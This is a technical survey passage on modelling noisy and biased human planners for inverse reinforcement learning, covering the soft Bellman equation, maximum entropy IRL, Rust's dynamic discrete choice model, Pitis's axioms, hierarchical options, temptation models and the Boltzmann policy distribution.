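McKelvey and Palfrey also reexamined their 1992 experiment on the centipede game, in which two players take turns. On each turn, a player can claim the larger of two sums of money, which ends the game, or pass, which doubles both sums and swaps who gets the larger one. In the four-move version, the first player can claim 40 cents immediately and leave 10 cents for the other. If both players always pass, the first gets $6.40 and the second $1.60.

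Two players who never make mistakes, and who know this about each other, would end the game immediately. The second player would take at the last move, so the first would take just before that, and so on back to the start. The real players did something quite different:

| | Move 1 | Move 2 | Move 3 | Move 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect play | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Observed rate of taking | 7% | 38% | 64% | 75% |
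| Noisy equilibrium, fitted | 16% | 27% | 37% | 69% |

The last row is Goeree and colleagues' fit with a single precision parameter. It reproduces the rising pattern but is well off at the third move. They also had to replace the exponential with a rule based on the ratio of two payoffs. Under the exponential rule, doubling all the payoffs has the same effect as doubling β, so players should become much more precise as the payoffs grow towards the end. But a quarter of them still passed at the last move, where passing halved their own payoff.

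McKelvey and Palfrey concluded that noise could account for behaviour previously attributed to altruism. This is evidence that people respond to other people's mistakes, but it barely tests whether they foresee their own. The second player moves twice, at moves 2 and 4, and in the fitted model she expects to take at move 4 only 69% of the time. If she expected always to take there, the same formula would put her rate of taking at move 2 at 24% instead of 27%. The observed rate was 38%, so the model's error is much larger than the difference we would need to detect.

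### The planner as a program

The idea entered preference inference partly through computer programs that simulate a person's planning. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, wrote theirs as two functions that call each other:

- One function, given a state, returns a noisy choice of action by the Boltzmann rule, using the expected utility of each action.
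- The other function computes that expected utility. It adds the immediate utility of the action to the average utility of what follows, and to find out what follows, it calls the first function to get the next action.

The recursion stops at a final state. The program chooses future actions by the same noisy rule as the present action, so it is a self-consistent planner when its separate setting for impatience is zero. Changing one function call so that it took the best action at each future step would make it an optimal-value planner. The paper calls its simplest version an "optimal agent", which is strictly true only when the noise parameter is infinite.

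Evans and Stuhlmüller also wrote an online textbook, *Modeling Agents with Probabilistic Programs* (2018), with John Salvatier and Daniel Filan. It introduces the noisy chooser with a single decision, where the two planners agree because there are no later choices to foresee. The book uses the Boltzmann rule because it is convenient, because psychologists have tested it on human choices, and because the choice probabilities vary smoothly with the utilities, which helps when inferring one from the other.

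Filan then stated the distinction explicitly in a 2018 paper with Cundy. In their model, which builds on the self-consistent planner, a person chooses between whole skills, such as driving to a familiar landmark, as well as single steps. A skill may also be noisy, but with a higher β than the choice between skills. The person therefore expects to carry out a routine more reliably than they chose it, a form of self-knowledge that a single β can't represent.

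### Do people allow for their own errors?

Goeree and colleagues think people in sport, business and politics clearly adjust to the mistakes they expect from themselves and others. That is plausible, but the experiments Goeree and colleagues describe mostly concern the mistakes of others.

One of the best experiments involves two sellers who each choose a price between 60 and 160. The seller with the lower price sells one unit, while the other has to match that price and sells only 0.8 of a unit. Each seller would do better to undercut the other slightly, so error-free sellers should end up at 60. The average price in the laboratory was 121. A noisy equilibrium predicts 128, using a precision parameter that the experimenters had estimated from a different game. When the seller with the higher price could sell only 0.2 of a unit, the average price was about 69 and the prediction was 78. The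 high prices in the first version are hard to explain without supposing that sellers took each other's noise into account.

They also had several rounds to learn about it. In the more competitive version, prices started at an average of 88 and then fell. Goeree and colleagues accept that beliefs may not match behaviour when a situation is new, and quote an experimentalist who said, "I like the QR but not the E." The same reservation applies to a single person. A commuter on her thousandth journey probably knows how often she gets on the wrong train, but on her first she can only guess. Modelling her as a self-consistent planner means assuming that her guess is exactly right.

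We can easily relax that assumption by letting the person choose with parameter β now but believe that they will choose with parameter β̂ later. An infinite β̂ gives the optimal-value planner, and β̂ = β gives the self-consistent one. Most people may well fall in between. Rampal and Stragliotto make a comparable change to the game-theoretic model by allowing players to differ in skill and to be unsure of each other's skill. In the ledge example, the walker favours the safe path only if β̂ is below about 0.11. The true β is 0.1, so even slight overconfidence is enough to remove that preference.

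Game theorists have also disagreed about whether a rational player should allow for their own future slips. In Reinhard Selten's trembling-hand equilibrium, players in a sequential game consider a small chance of error at every later move, including their own. Eric van Damme proposed an alternative in which players allow for their opponents' mistakes but assume they will make none themselves. Jean-François Mertens preferred van Damme's version because it never leads a player to adopt a plan when another is at least as good in every case and better in some. At the ledge, "take the risky path and step on" always yields 10, so on this view the safe path is an inferior plan. The counterargument is that a walker who slips 12% of the time can choose the better plan and still fail to carry it out.

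Evans and colleagues provide some evidence that people attribute this sort of foresight to others. Their model includes people who give too much weight to immediate rewards, and who may or may not realise that they will do so again later. They showed 120 participants one of two routes through a small town, taken by someone who had previously seemed to prefer a vegetarian cafe:

- One route headed for the cafe, passed a doughnut shop on the way and ended there.
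- The other reached the cafe by a longer way round that avoided the doughnut shop.

Participants gave the highest ratings to the explanations that the first person had given in to temptation and that the second had avoided it. The detour looks a lot like the walker's choice of the safe path. However, the participants were interpreting someone else's movements, and temptation is a different kind of failing from noise. A person can know that they always give in to doughnuts without knowing how often they misread a departure board. In Evans and colleagues' program, by contrast, even the person who doesn't foresee the temptation accurately predicts their own random slips.

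According to the textbook, this difference matters because many human errors are systematic. A smoker, for example, may have tried to quit several times and still want to, yet smoke every day. If he avoids parties where other people smoke, he is allowing for a particular weakness that he knows about. The self-consistent planner can't represent that weakness, because it foresees only that it will sometimes take worse actions, and less often the worse they are.

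A direct test would need a single person, known payoffs and a later step at which that person sometimes fails. In the ledge example, an optimal-value planner never takes the safe path more than half the time, whatever β is, because it always values the ledge at 10. If clumsy people mostly chose the safe path, that would be evidence against this model, provided the experimenter could rule out a dislike of risk.

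## A planner who values having a choice

The self-consistent walker values the ledge at 7.6, less than the 10 for a clean step, because it may slip. The soft planner values the same ledge at 11.3, which is more than the best thing that can happen there. It feeds the Boltzmann rule with Q-values from these two equations:

V(s) = (1/β) log Σ_a exp(βQ(s,a))

Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + γE[V(s′)]

Together they make up the soft Bellman equation. It replaces the maximum over Q-values in the ordinary Bellman equation, which defines Q\*, with the logarithm of a sum of exponentials. At β = 0.1, the ledge is worth 10 × log(exp(1) + exp(−1)), or 11.3. The soft walker compares this with 8 at the fork and takes the risky path 58% of the time, while the optimal-value walker takes it 55% of the time and the self-consistent walker 49%.

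The extra value is an entropy bonus. The denominator of the Boltzmann rule equals exp(βV(s)), so taking the logarithm of the rule and rearranging gives

V(s) = Q(s,a) − (1/β) log π(a|s)

This holds for every action. If we average the right-hand side over the actions, weighting each by its probability, we get

V(s) = Σ_a π(a|s)Q(s,a) + (1/β)H(π(s))

At the ledge, the average value is 7.6 and the entropy is 0.365. Dividing the entropy by β gives a bonus of 3.65, for a total of 11.3. With n actions, the bonus reaches its maximum of (1/β) log n when all the actions are equally good. It is close to zero when one action is far better than the rest.

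Kang (2026) proves in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* that the Boltzmann policy also maximizes the sum of average value and bonus. The soft planner is therefore optimal by its own standard, unlike the other two planners.

### One reward, one policy

If two guesses at the state values, V₁ and V₂, differ by at most D in any state, the Q-values they imply differ by at most γD, because both use the same rewards. Each term exp(βQ₁(s,a)) then lies between exp(−βγD) and exp(βγD) times the matching term exp(βQ₂(s,a)), and the same bounds hold for the sums over actions. Taking logarithms and dividing by β shows that the updated values differ by at most γD.

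The update is therefore a γ-contraction, meaning that it shrinks the largest disagreement between two guesses to at most γ times its previous size. As with Q\*, this means there cannot be two different solutions. Banach's fixed-point theorem guarantees that a solution exists and that repeated updates converge to it from any starting guess. Each reward therefore gives exactly one soft policy, even if the person can return to the same state forever. Backward induction could not guarantee exactly one policy for the self-consistent planner in that case.

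### Reasons the observer cannot see

Economists derived these equations first. In 1987 John Rust published a model of how Harold Zurcher decided when a bus company should replace its engines. In this kind of model, known as dynamic discrete choice, hidden circumstances such as the commuter's heavy bag add a private taste shock to the reward of each action at every step. The person sees these shocks just before choosing.

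If the shocks follow the Gumbel distribution, the value of the best option has a simple formula. Let the score of action a be βQ(s,a) plus a Gumbel shock. The probability that every score falls below x is

Π_a exp(−e^(−(x − βQ(s,a)))) = exp(−e^(−x) Σ_a e^(βQ(s,a)))

The maximum over actions of βQ(s,a) plus a Gumbel shock also has a Gumbel distribution, shifted up by log Σ exp(βQ(s,a)). Once we shift the shocks to average zero and divide by β, the expected value of the best option is the soft V(s). This is the value the person expects from choosing after seeing the shocks.

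When someone takes an action they rarely take, it must come with a large shock, worth −(1/β) log π(a|s) on average. At the ledge, the average shock is 1.3 for stepping on and 21.3 for going over the edge, so each action is worth 11.3 when the walker takes it. On this account, a walker who goes over the edge has jumped for a reason the observer can't see, rather than slipped.

The entropy bonus is the average of these hidden gains. Rawat and Rust point out that economists treat it as a reward that people receive but observers don't see, whereas researchers in inverse reinforcement learning treat it as a preference for randomising. Rawat and Rust see no clear reason why anyone should care how random their own policy is.

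The economists' version also makes strong assumptions. The shocks must follow the Gumbel distribution, be independent of each other, and be drawn anew at every step. If the commuter avoids platform 2 all winter because of a draught, the model has to treat each morning as a separate coincidence. Rawat and Rust call these assumptions restrictive and defend them mainly on computational grounds. Normally distributed shocks, for example, give no simple formula for the values or the choice probabilities.

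### The least committed guess

The machine learning version began with what an observer is entitled to conclude from a set of routes. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, described each route by its features, such as the miles of each type of road and the number of left turns. They wanted a probability distribution over routes whose average features match those of real drivers. Many distributions do, so they chose the one with the most entropy, because any other would favour some routes for reasons that the data don't supply. The result is a Boltzmann distribution over whole paths:

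P(path) = exp(total reward of the path) / Z

The reward is a weighted sum of the features, and Z is the sum of the numerators for all possible paths. The model has no separate β because the weights already set the scale. The observer fits the weights by raising a feature's weight when the drivers' paths contain more of that feature than the model predicts, and lowering it when they contain less. The entropy here reflects the observer's caution and need not correspond to anything the drivers want.

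Ziebart and colleagues tested the model on more than 100,000 miles of driving by 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. They fitted it to a fifth of the usable trips and used the other 7,403 to test its predictions:

| Model | Distance shared with the real route | Routes at least 90% correct | Average log probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% | none |
| Optimal-value planner | 77.3% | 50.4% | −7.91 |
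| Maximum entropy | 78.8% | 53.0% | −6.85 |

The maximum entropy model is only slightly better at predicting the route, but its advantage in log probability is larger. It gives a typical recorded route about 2.9 times as much probability as the optimal-value planner does. Part of this advantage may come from Ziebart and colleagues' shortcut of fitting their model within a fixed class of reasonably good routes instead of all possible ones.

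They attribute the optimal-value planner's weakness to what they call label bias. Suppose three equally good routes lead from A to B, and two of them share a first road before splitting. The optimal-value planner chooses evenly at each fork, so it gives the separate route 50% and the other two 25% each. The maximum entropy model gives each route a third. The soft planner produces the same split one step at a time. It takes the shared road 67% of the time at every β, because the fork ahead adds a bonus of (log 2)/β to that road's value. The self-consistent planner takes the shared road 50% of the time, as the optimal-value planner does. An experimenter could therefore use this layout to test for the bonus without knowing how reliable people are.

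Whether 50% is a mistake depends on how different the two later routes are. If they are separate roads with separate traffic, a driver who takes the shared road has two chances of finding a clear route, so the driver should favour the shared road. If they are two lanes of the same road, this is the problem of the red bus and the blue bus again. Splitting the decision into two steps solved that problem for the optimal-value planner, but it doesn't for the soft planner, which predicts 67% for the buses either way.

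The path model also needs Z to be finite, which isn't guaranteed without discounting, even if every reward is negative. Suppose a driver in a car park can leave, for a reward of 0, or do another lap by either of two lanes, for a reward of −0.5. Each further lap doubles the number of paths and multiplies the weight of each by exp(−0.5), or about 0.61. The total weight of the paths with a given number of laps therefore grows by 21% with each extra lap, so Z is infinite. Ziebart and colleagues note that Z can't be infinite at the best-fitting reward weights if the recorded drivers all reach their destinations.

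### Whole paths and single steps

The soft planner and the path model agree exactly when actions have certain outcomes and rewards are not discounted. In that case the probability of each step satisfies

log π(a_t|s_t) = β[R_t + V(s_(t+1)) − V(s_t)]

If we add this up along a path, the value of every intermediate state appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so it cancels. This leaves β times the total reward, minus βV(s₀). The probability of the path is therefore proportional to exp(β × total reward). This is why the soft walker takes the risky path 58% of the time, the same as the walker who had to choose a complete plan at the fork. The values no longer cancel when γ is below 1.

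The two models disagree in a more damaging way when outcomes are random. Suppose the commuter can take a train worth 6, or an unreliable one that is worth 10 half the time and 0 otherwise. At β = 1, the soft planner compares 6 with the average of 5 and takes the unreliable train 27% of the time. The path model instead multiplies the weight of each path by the chance of its random outcomes. The unreliable train gets 0.5 × exp(10) + 0.5 × exp(0), about 11,000, and the safe one gets exp(6), about 400, so the model predicts that she takes the unreliable train 96% of the time.

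The model gives extra probability to lucky journeys, although the planner can't control luck. Rawat and Rust explain that entropy over whole paths includes the world's randomness as well as the person's, which makes the model risk-seeking. Ziebart and colleagues derived their formula for random settings by assuming that randomness has little effect on behaviour. Their road network was deterministic, so the problem didn't affect the taxi results.

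Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, dealt with settings where people learn new information as they go. Causal entropy counts only the uncertainty of each action, given what the person knows when taking it:

H_c(π) = E[ −Σ_t γᵗ log π(a_t|s_t) ]

The observer now looks for the policy with the most causal entropy among those that match the person's average features. This policy is the soft planner's, with a reward that is a weighted sum of the features. Ziebart's *Modeling Purposeful Adaptive Behavior with the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (2010) applied the approach to taxi routes, pedestrians and multi-player games.

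The two traditions had reached the same model. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Explicit Policy Estimates* (Sanghvi, Usami and colleagues, 2021) shows that Rust's method and maximum causal entropy adjust the weights in the same direction at every step when the reward is linear in the features. Kang proves that both models give the same Q-values, policy and distribution of recorded behaviour when the shocks average zero and have the matching scale. An observer with only a record of states and actions therefore can't tell whether someone had private reasons for their choices or randomised.

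### Pitis's axioms

Pitis derives the soft planner without assuming either taste shocks or a wish to be unpredictable. He starts from a conflict with expected utility theory, which values a lottery at the average of its outcomes. If an agent's own random choice counts as a lottery, its value is the plain average that the self-consistent planner uses, and there is no room for a bonus. Pitis therefore applies the averaging rule only to randomness in the environment, and uses other axioms to value the agent's choices:

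| Axiom | What it requires | What it contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | The agent values a lottery run by nature at its average | The average over next states |
| Dynamic consistency | The agent ranks two plans with the same first action by what follows that action | With expected utility, a reward plus a discounted future value |
| Policy IIA | The odds between two actions depend only on the difference in their values | The exponential rule |
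| Value IIA | An action's probability depends only on how much value the agent would lose without it | The entropy bonus |
| Monotonicity | Better actions are more likely, and improving an option never makes the choice less valuable | A positive β, and a unique solution |

IIA stands for independence of irrelevant alternatives. Pitis also has to assume that the averaging rule still applies when the agent will choose at random in the next state.

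Value IIA is the new axiom. Let f(p) be the loss from removing an action that the agent chooses with probability p. With two actions, the value of having both is Q₁ + f(π₂) if we add the second to the first, and Q₂ + f(π₁) if we add the first to the second. These must be equal, so

f(π₁) − f(π₂) = Q₁ − Q₂ = (1/β) log(π₁/π₂)

The function f(p) = −(1/β) log(1 − p) satisfies this equation. Pitis shows that it is the only solution if we also require the total value of three actions to be the same whatever order we add them in. With this f, the value of two actions is Q₁ − (1/β) log π₁, which is the soft value. At the ledge, removing the option to slip lowers the value by 1.3. At β = 0.1, a loss of that size always means that the removed action had a probability of 12%.

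Pitis calls the axiom a strong assumption on which much of the proof depends. The self-consistent planner violates it, because removing one of several equal options leaves their average value unchanged, whether that option had a 50% chance of being chosen (out of two) or a 10% chance (out of ten). But this counts against the planner only if losing one of ten equal options should make the planner worse off, which is the point in dispute.

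Pitis offers two alternatives to Value IIA. One requires the value of a choice to rise at the rate π(a|s) as Q(s,a) rises, and the other requires the bonus to be a sum of separate terms, one for each action. Given the other axioms, all three are equivalent, so the alternatives make the assumption easier to judge but don't provide independent support for it. Pitis accepts that his axioms don't explain why choice is valuable. He also doesn't offer them as a description of people, which an observer needs.

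### Is a chance to fall worth having?

The two planners disagree most clearly about extra options. Put a railing on the ledge, so that the walker can only continue, and the ledge is worth 10 to everyone. Taking the railing away adds the option of falling:

| Planner | Value with a railing | Value without one |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal-value | 10 | 10 |
| Self-consistent | 10 | 7.6 |
| Soft | 10 | 11.3 |

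The self-consistent walker would give up as much as 2.4 in reward to have a railing, while the soft walker would give up as much as 1.3 to remove it. An extra option always adds a positive term to the soft planner's sum, so it can never lower the value, but a bad option can lower the self-consistent planner's average. If falling is an accident, the self-consistent planner is clearly right to value the railing.

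The self-consistent model is less convincing when an existing option improves. Suppose someone puts a mattress under the ledge, so that a fall costs 5 instead of 10. The self-consistent walker now falls 18% of the time instead of 12%, and the ledge's value drops from 7.6 to 7.3, while its soft value rises to 12.0. It would be odd for a mattress to make a ledge less attractive, and Pitis's monotonicity axiom rules this out.

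The soft planner overvalues the commuter's route with five changes, but this error has an unexpected benefit. At β = 0.2 and without discounting, the soft-planning commuter values the route at 12.0, although its reward never exceeds 9, because she counts each of the five wrong trains as an option worth having. She takes the route 77% of the time, compared with 65% for the optimal-value commuter and 33% for the self-consistent one. But because she overvalues the rest of the trip, she is more careful on the way. At the first change, she picks the right train 91% of the time, compared with 67% for the self-consistent commuter. Her average reward is about 5.2, compared with about 4.8 for each of the other two.

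Pitis proves that, in general, the soft planner's actual reward, excluding the entropy bonus, never falls as β rises. The soft policy maximizes a weighted sum of reward and entropy, so giving entropy less weight can't lower the reward.

The bonus can also build up over time. Suppose someone has to press one of two identical buttons at every step forever, and neither does anything. With γ = 0.9 and β = 1, the soft value of this situation is 0.69/(1 − 0.9), or 6.9. With one button it is zero. The soft planner would therefore give up almost 7 units of real reward to have the second button.

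### When the bonus is real

In the economists' account, the bonus is a real benefit if the person learns something at the moment of choice, acts on it, and would be worse off if someone else had fixed the action in advance. A commuter who can read the departure board gains from having two trains to choose from, even if they are equally good on average. The gain is smaller than the formula implies if the same signal failure delays both trains, because the formula assumes independent shocks. If she gets on the wrong train because she is half asleep, she gains nothing from having the choice.

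Limited thinking can also explain noisy choice, but it leads to a different value. Ortega and Braun's account subtracts a penalty when a person departs from a default. If the default is uniform over n actions, the value is the soft value minus (log n)/β, a formula known as mellowmax. The ledge is then worth 4.3, and the walker takes the risky path 41% of the time. The walker still falls 12% of the time at the ledge. This rate of falling is consistent with a ledge value of 4.3, 7.6, 10 or 11.3, depending on why the walker falls and whether it allows for this in advance.

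People may also find extra options a burden, a possibility that Fudenberg and Strzalecki studied in 2015 under the name of choice aversion.

Observers often have practical reasons to use the soft planner anyway. Each reward gives one policy, and the policy changes smoothly with the reward. Rawat and Rust add that maximum causal entropy makes the search for reward weights a convex problem, so an algorithm cannot get stuck on a solution that is only locally best. These advantages make the observer's work easier, but they are not evidence that the person enjoys having more options.

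The difference matters when someone uses the model to decide what would be good for people. A transport authority that counts the bonus as a benefit will value adding a second, identical bus at (log 2)/β for every trip by bus, or 0.69 at β = 1. Passengers gain that much only if the two buses differ from day to day in ways that passengers can see but the authority can't.

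## Planners that copy human limits or learn them from data

None of the planners described so far allows for systematic errors, such as those of the daily smoker who wants to quit. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. We conclude that the student wanted to finish on time because people commonly underestimate how long a task will take. With a Boltzmann planner, we would have no reason to conclude this, since the student might instead have overestimated the work and wanted to finish even later.

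A repeated error, unlike random slips, doesn't average out over a long record. Suppose a driver can take a direct road or a longer one whose reward is 2 lower. At β = 1, the Boltzmann rule gives the longer road a probability of 12%, but she takes it on all five trips because it is the road she knows. An observer compares the true reward with one under which she enjoys the longer road enough to make the two roads equally good. The five trips are about 1,300 times as likely under this second reward as under the true one. Ten such trips would be 1.7 million times as likely, so more data makes the observer more confident in the wrong reward.

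### Choosing between routines

Cundy and Filan traced much of this structure to people planning in chunks. Someone crossing a city chooses between walking, a taxi and public transport, and may never think of borrowing a friend's bicycle, even if that would be fastest. If she takes a taxi, an observer who assumes she considered every possibility may conclude that she likes sitting in taxis.

Their model uses options, a standard device in reinforcement learning for skills that take several steps. An option has three parts: the states where the person can start it, a policy to follow while it runs, and a probability of stopping in each state. A single action counts as an option that stops after one step. The person chooses option o in state s with probability

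π(o|s) ∝ exp(βQ^π(s,o))

One model adds options, or routines of several actions, to the self-consistent planner's list of actions. An option's Q-value includes both the reward collected while it runs and the value of the state where it ends.

The observer sees only the individual steps. Two moves north and one west could be three decisions or a single routine, so the likelihood has to add up every possible reading:

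P(steps | R) = Σ P(steps | options) × P(options | R)

The sum runs over all sequences of options that could have produced the record. If any stretch of a 20-step record could be a single option, there are 2¹⁹, or about 524,000, ways to divide the record. That number doubles with each added step, which is the method's main practical limit.

#### A taxi driver with habits

Cundy and Filan first tried the model on a simulated taxi driver in a grid of 25 squares with four landmarks. The driver gets a reward of −1 for each move, −10 for a failed attempt to pick up or drop off the passenger, and +20 for delivering the passenger. Up to five squares carry no penalty for entering, perhaps because they have little traffic, and the observer has to work out which. Cundy and Filan report about 6.7 million candidate rewards, but there are only 68,406 distinct sets of squares, so they seem to have counted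 different orderings of the same squares as different rewards.

The driver's routines are useful but not ideal. For example, she might know the way to her workplace, one square east of a landmark, and so reach the landmark by driving to work and then turning back west. As the trips accumulated, an observer who knew her routines stayed confident in the true reward, while one who used the flat self-consistent planner, which has no routines, became steadily more confident that the true reward was wrong.

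In a harder test, the observer didn't know the routines, only that she had at most three, each leading to one of 16 squares near the landmarks. That allows 697 combinations. After five trips, the hierarchical model gave the true reward a probability of 0.55, while the flat model gave it less than 0.03.

This comparison shows how badly the flat model can fail, but it isn't evidence about people, because Cundy and Filan built the driver to plan in routines. It holds when the observer has the correct β of 0.8 and a short list of routines that includes the real ones.

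#### Finding a way through Wikipedia

Cundy and Filan took their human data from Wikispeedia, an online game in which players try to get from one Wikipedia article to another in as few clicks as possible. They split the dataset's thousands of games evenly into training and test sets. Their model gave each click a reward of −1 and the target page a reward of 20, with γ = 0.9.

The routines led to the pages that players visited most often in the training games, such as "United States", "Europe" and "Earth". The best fit had about 150 routines, with β = 0.4 for the choice between options. Cundy and Filan fixed β at 3.0 within a routine, after finding that other values well above 0.4 made little difference. They suggest that a typical player knows one or two hundred topics well enough to navigate to them expertly and is fairly lost elsewhere. Without routines, changing β had almost no effect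 on the fit.

The test was to identify a player's target from the first few clicks, given a choice between the real target and a random page equally far from the player's current page. Random guessing would be right half the time. The flat planner averaged 62% accuracy and the hierarchical planner 66%. The hierarchical planner roughly matched an earlier method based on text similarity between articles, but was less accurate than the best method, which used hand-made features.

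A gain of four points is modest, and some of it may not come from a better theory of planning. The hierarchical model used a list of pages that players tend to pass through, taken from the training games, while the flat model's only adjustable parameter was β. A flat model that favoured popular pages would have been a useful comparison.

#### The same idea in robotics

Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling (2025), in *Rational Inverse Reasoning*, use a similar two-level model to teach a robot from one to three demonstrations. One parameter, β_plan, governs how reliably the demonstrator picks a good strategy, such as which object to move first. Another, β_traj, governs how efficiently they carry it out. The model doesn't score a strategy by its cheapest possible execution. It uses

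F = −(1/β_traj) log E[ exp(−β_traj × cost) ]

where E averages over the ways the robot's planning software might carry the strategy out, and ways that fail count as zero. A strategy gets a low F if many ways of executing it are cheap. This is the mellowmax value from the limited-thinking account, with a minus sign because it measures cost, so the demonstrator here is closer to a soft planner than to Cundy and Filan's self-consistent one.

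A vision-language model (a language model that also takes images) receives the demonstrations and writes candidate rewards as short Python programs. The planner then scores each program by how sensible the demonstration would be if the demonstrator were pursuing that reward. A detour counts as evidence of a subgoal only if a more direct plan was available.

After three demonstrations of simulated tasks that involved arranging objects by position, the robot succeeded in new scenes 59% of the time, compared with 22% when the vision-language model worked without the planner's scores. On four long tasks with a real robot arm, the method identified the demonstrator's aim in three. Planning from its programs succeeded in 57% of new scenes, compared with 10% without the scores. These results are good evidence that scoring explanations with a planner helps. Zandonati and colleagues didn't compare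 two levels of noise with one, so it's still unclear whether the hierarchy itself matters.

### Temptation and the long way round

Routines explain errors that come from saving effort. Evans and colleagues modelled a different kind, in which people make plans and then abandon them. Many people prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but when the thirtieth day comes they take the $100. Hyperbolic discounting can produce this reversal because it divides a reward at delay d by 1 + kd, where k measures impatience. A one-day delay therefore matters a lot today and very little a month from now. Ordinary discounting can't produce the reversal, because it multiplies a reward by the same γ for each extra day of waiting, whenever that day falls.

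Evans and colleagues distinguish naive planners, who don't foresee their own impatience, from sophisticated planners, who do. In their program, the two differ only in the delay they use to predict their own later choices. For a choice d steps ahead, the naive planner runs her decision rule with delay d, and the sophisticated planner runs it with delay 0, which is the delay she will actually face when she makes that choice.

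Take k = 1, and let a doughnut be worth 6 and a meal at a vegetarian cafe 10. The cafe is six minutes away by the direct road, which passes a doughnut shop after five. A longer road reaches the cafe in seven minutes and avoids the shop. There is also another branch of the doughnut shop four minutes away in the opposite direction. From the starting point, the options look like this:

| Destination | Minutes | Discounted value |
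|---|---|---|
| Cafe, direct road | 6 | 10/7 = 1.43 |
| Cafe, longer road | 7 | 10/8 = 1.25 |
| Doughnut shop, opposite direction | 4 | 6/5 = 1.20 |
| Doughnut shop on the direct road | 5 | 6/6 = 1.00 |

The naive planner sets off for the cafe by the direct road. When she reaches the doughnut shop, the doughnut is worth 6 and the cafe, a minute further on, is discounted to 10/2 = 5, so she stops for the doughnut. The sophisticated planner predicts that she would do the same on the direct road, so she takes the longer road to the cafe.

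An observer who assumes ordinary discounting can't explain either route with any pair of values for the two kinds of food, because someone who wanted a doughnut would have gone to the nearer branch and someone who wanted the cafe would have walked straight there. That observer has to treat the route as noise, unless the person likes the walk. An observer who allows for temptation can work out a range for the cafe's value. If a doughnut is worth 6, the cafe is worth between 8.4 and 12 if the person took the naive route, and between 9.6 and 12 if the person took the detour. The upper limit is 12 in both cases because, above that value, the person could walk past the doughnuts without stopping.

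The same detour therefore implies different tastes under different assumptions about the person. Evans and colleagues add a further possibility, a noodle shop that has closed without the person necessarily knowing:

| Assumption about the person | What the detour implies |
|---|---|
| Foresees temptation | Prefers the cafe, but not by enough to resist a nearby doughnut |
| Thinks the noodle shop is open | Prefers noodles and settled for the cafe |
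| Is merely noisy | Likes the walk, or made a mistake |

Evans and colleagues asked 71 people to explain one of the two routes, without giving them any background on the person who took it. Participants cited false beliefs and simple preferences more often than temptation, and the researchers' model ranked the explanations similarly. Temptation fits the routes only if the value of the cafe falls in a narrow range, such as 9.6 to 12 in this example, so Bayes' rule assigns it a lower probability.

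The model can also infer that someone prefers what they choose less often. In another test, a person went to the doughnut chain twice and the cafe once, taking the detour. The model assigned a 59% probability to the person preferring the cafe, and 54% of 50 participants agreed that the person did. The participants may have been evenly split, since the margin of error on their figure is 7 points. Like the earlier experiments, this test uses human judgement as the standard, and Evans and colleagues list finding a better one as a priority.

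A bias that the observer understands can even help the observer infer rewards. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example with two rewards near a hole. A rational walker keeps away from the hole whatever the rewards are, so the route carries no information about them. An optimistic walker takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, so the observer can infer which one is larger.

### Errors that persist

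Models like these require someone to guess the bias in advance. In *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, Cassidy Laidlaw and Anca Dragan sought a planner that allows for consistent errors without specifying them. In their example, a person walks to work by route A four days in a row, although route B is shorter. Given that the person wants a short walk, the usual Boltzmann model still predicts route B on the fifth day because it treats each day's choice as independent of the earlier ones.

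Laidlaw and Dragan's alternative is to apply the exponential to whole policies:

P(π) ∝ P₀(π) exp(βJ(π))

J(π) is the expected total reward of following π, and P₀ is the weight each policy has before rewards are considered. The chosen P₀ gives more weight to policies that nearly always take the same action in the same state. The person draws one policy and keeps it, so earlier actions help predict later ones.

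Suppose β is 1 and taking route A every day gives 2 less total reward than taking route B every day. With the P₀ that Laidlaw and Dragan used, the probability of taking route A is 20% on the first day. It rises to 71% after one day on route A and to 93% after four days.

The calculation is much harder in a large environment because the distribution covers every possible policy. Laidlaw and Dragan approximated the distribution with a neural network that takes the current state and a list of 1,000 random numbers. Each list produces a different policy, and they trained the network to make the policies earn a high reward while staying as varied as possible. They then sampled 50,000 policies, ran each one, and trained another network on the results to predict a player's next action from the player's earlier actions.

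They tested the predictions on recordings of people playing Overcooked, a game in which two players cook and deliver soup together. Each recording lasts about three minutes:

- The ordinary Boltzmann model, in this case the soft planner, did no better than random guessing in any of the three kitchens.
- An optimal policy, trained by playing with copies of itself, did no better than random guessing either.
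- The distribution over policies did nearly as well as a network trained to imitate other people's games, although it had used no human data before the game began.

Players in Overcooked stand still most of the time. When Laidlaw and Dragan left out those moments, the soft planner's predictions improved but were still worse than those of the other two human models. They also did not fit β to the players, instead using β = 10, the noisiest setting at which their simulated cooks still scored well. A better β might have improved the predictions, but the soft planner cannot learn from a player's habits at any β.

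Laidlaw and Dragan also trained artificial partners to cook with a simulated human. Partners trained with the new model scored higher in all three kitchens than partners trained with the soft planner. Giving a partner a memory of the human's earlier actions made little difference, which is surprising because the model's main advantage is that it learns from those actions. They suspect that partners with memory are hard to train.

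The reward was known in all these experiments, and inferring an unknown reward was left to future work. The two-route example suggests how that inference would behave. Suppose the observer isn't sure whether the walker minds the extra distance or finds the routes equally good. One day on route A favours indifference by about 2.5 to 1. Four independent choices would favour it by 37 to 1, but under this model four days favour it by only 3.4 to 1, since the later days mostly confirm a habit. This avoids the false confidence of the observer who watched the driver take her familiar road. However, repetition reveals very little, so the observer has to see the person in new situations.

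### Learning the planner from behaviour

Without further assumptions, an observer can't learn the reward by fitting it together with a flexible planner, such as a neural network, however much behaviour they see. Armstrong and Mindermann proved this in 2018, and Shah and colleagues give a one-line version of the proof. Let π be the observed policy. A planner that ignores the reward and always returns π matches the behaviour whatever the reward is, so every reward fits the data perfectly.

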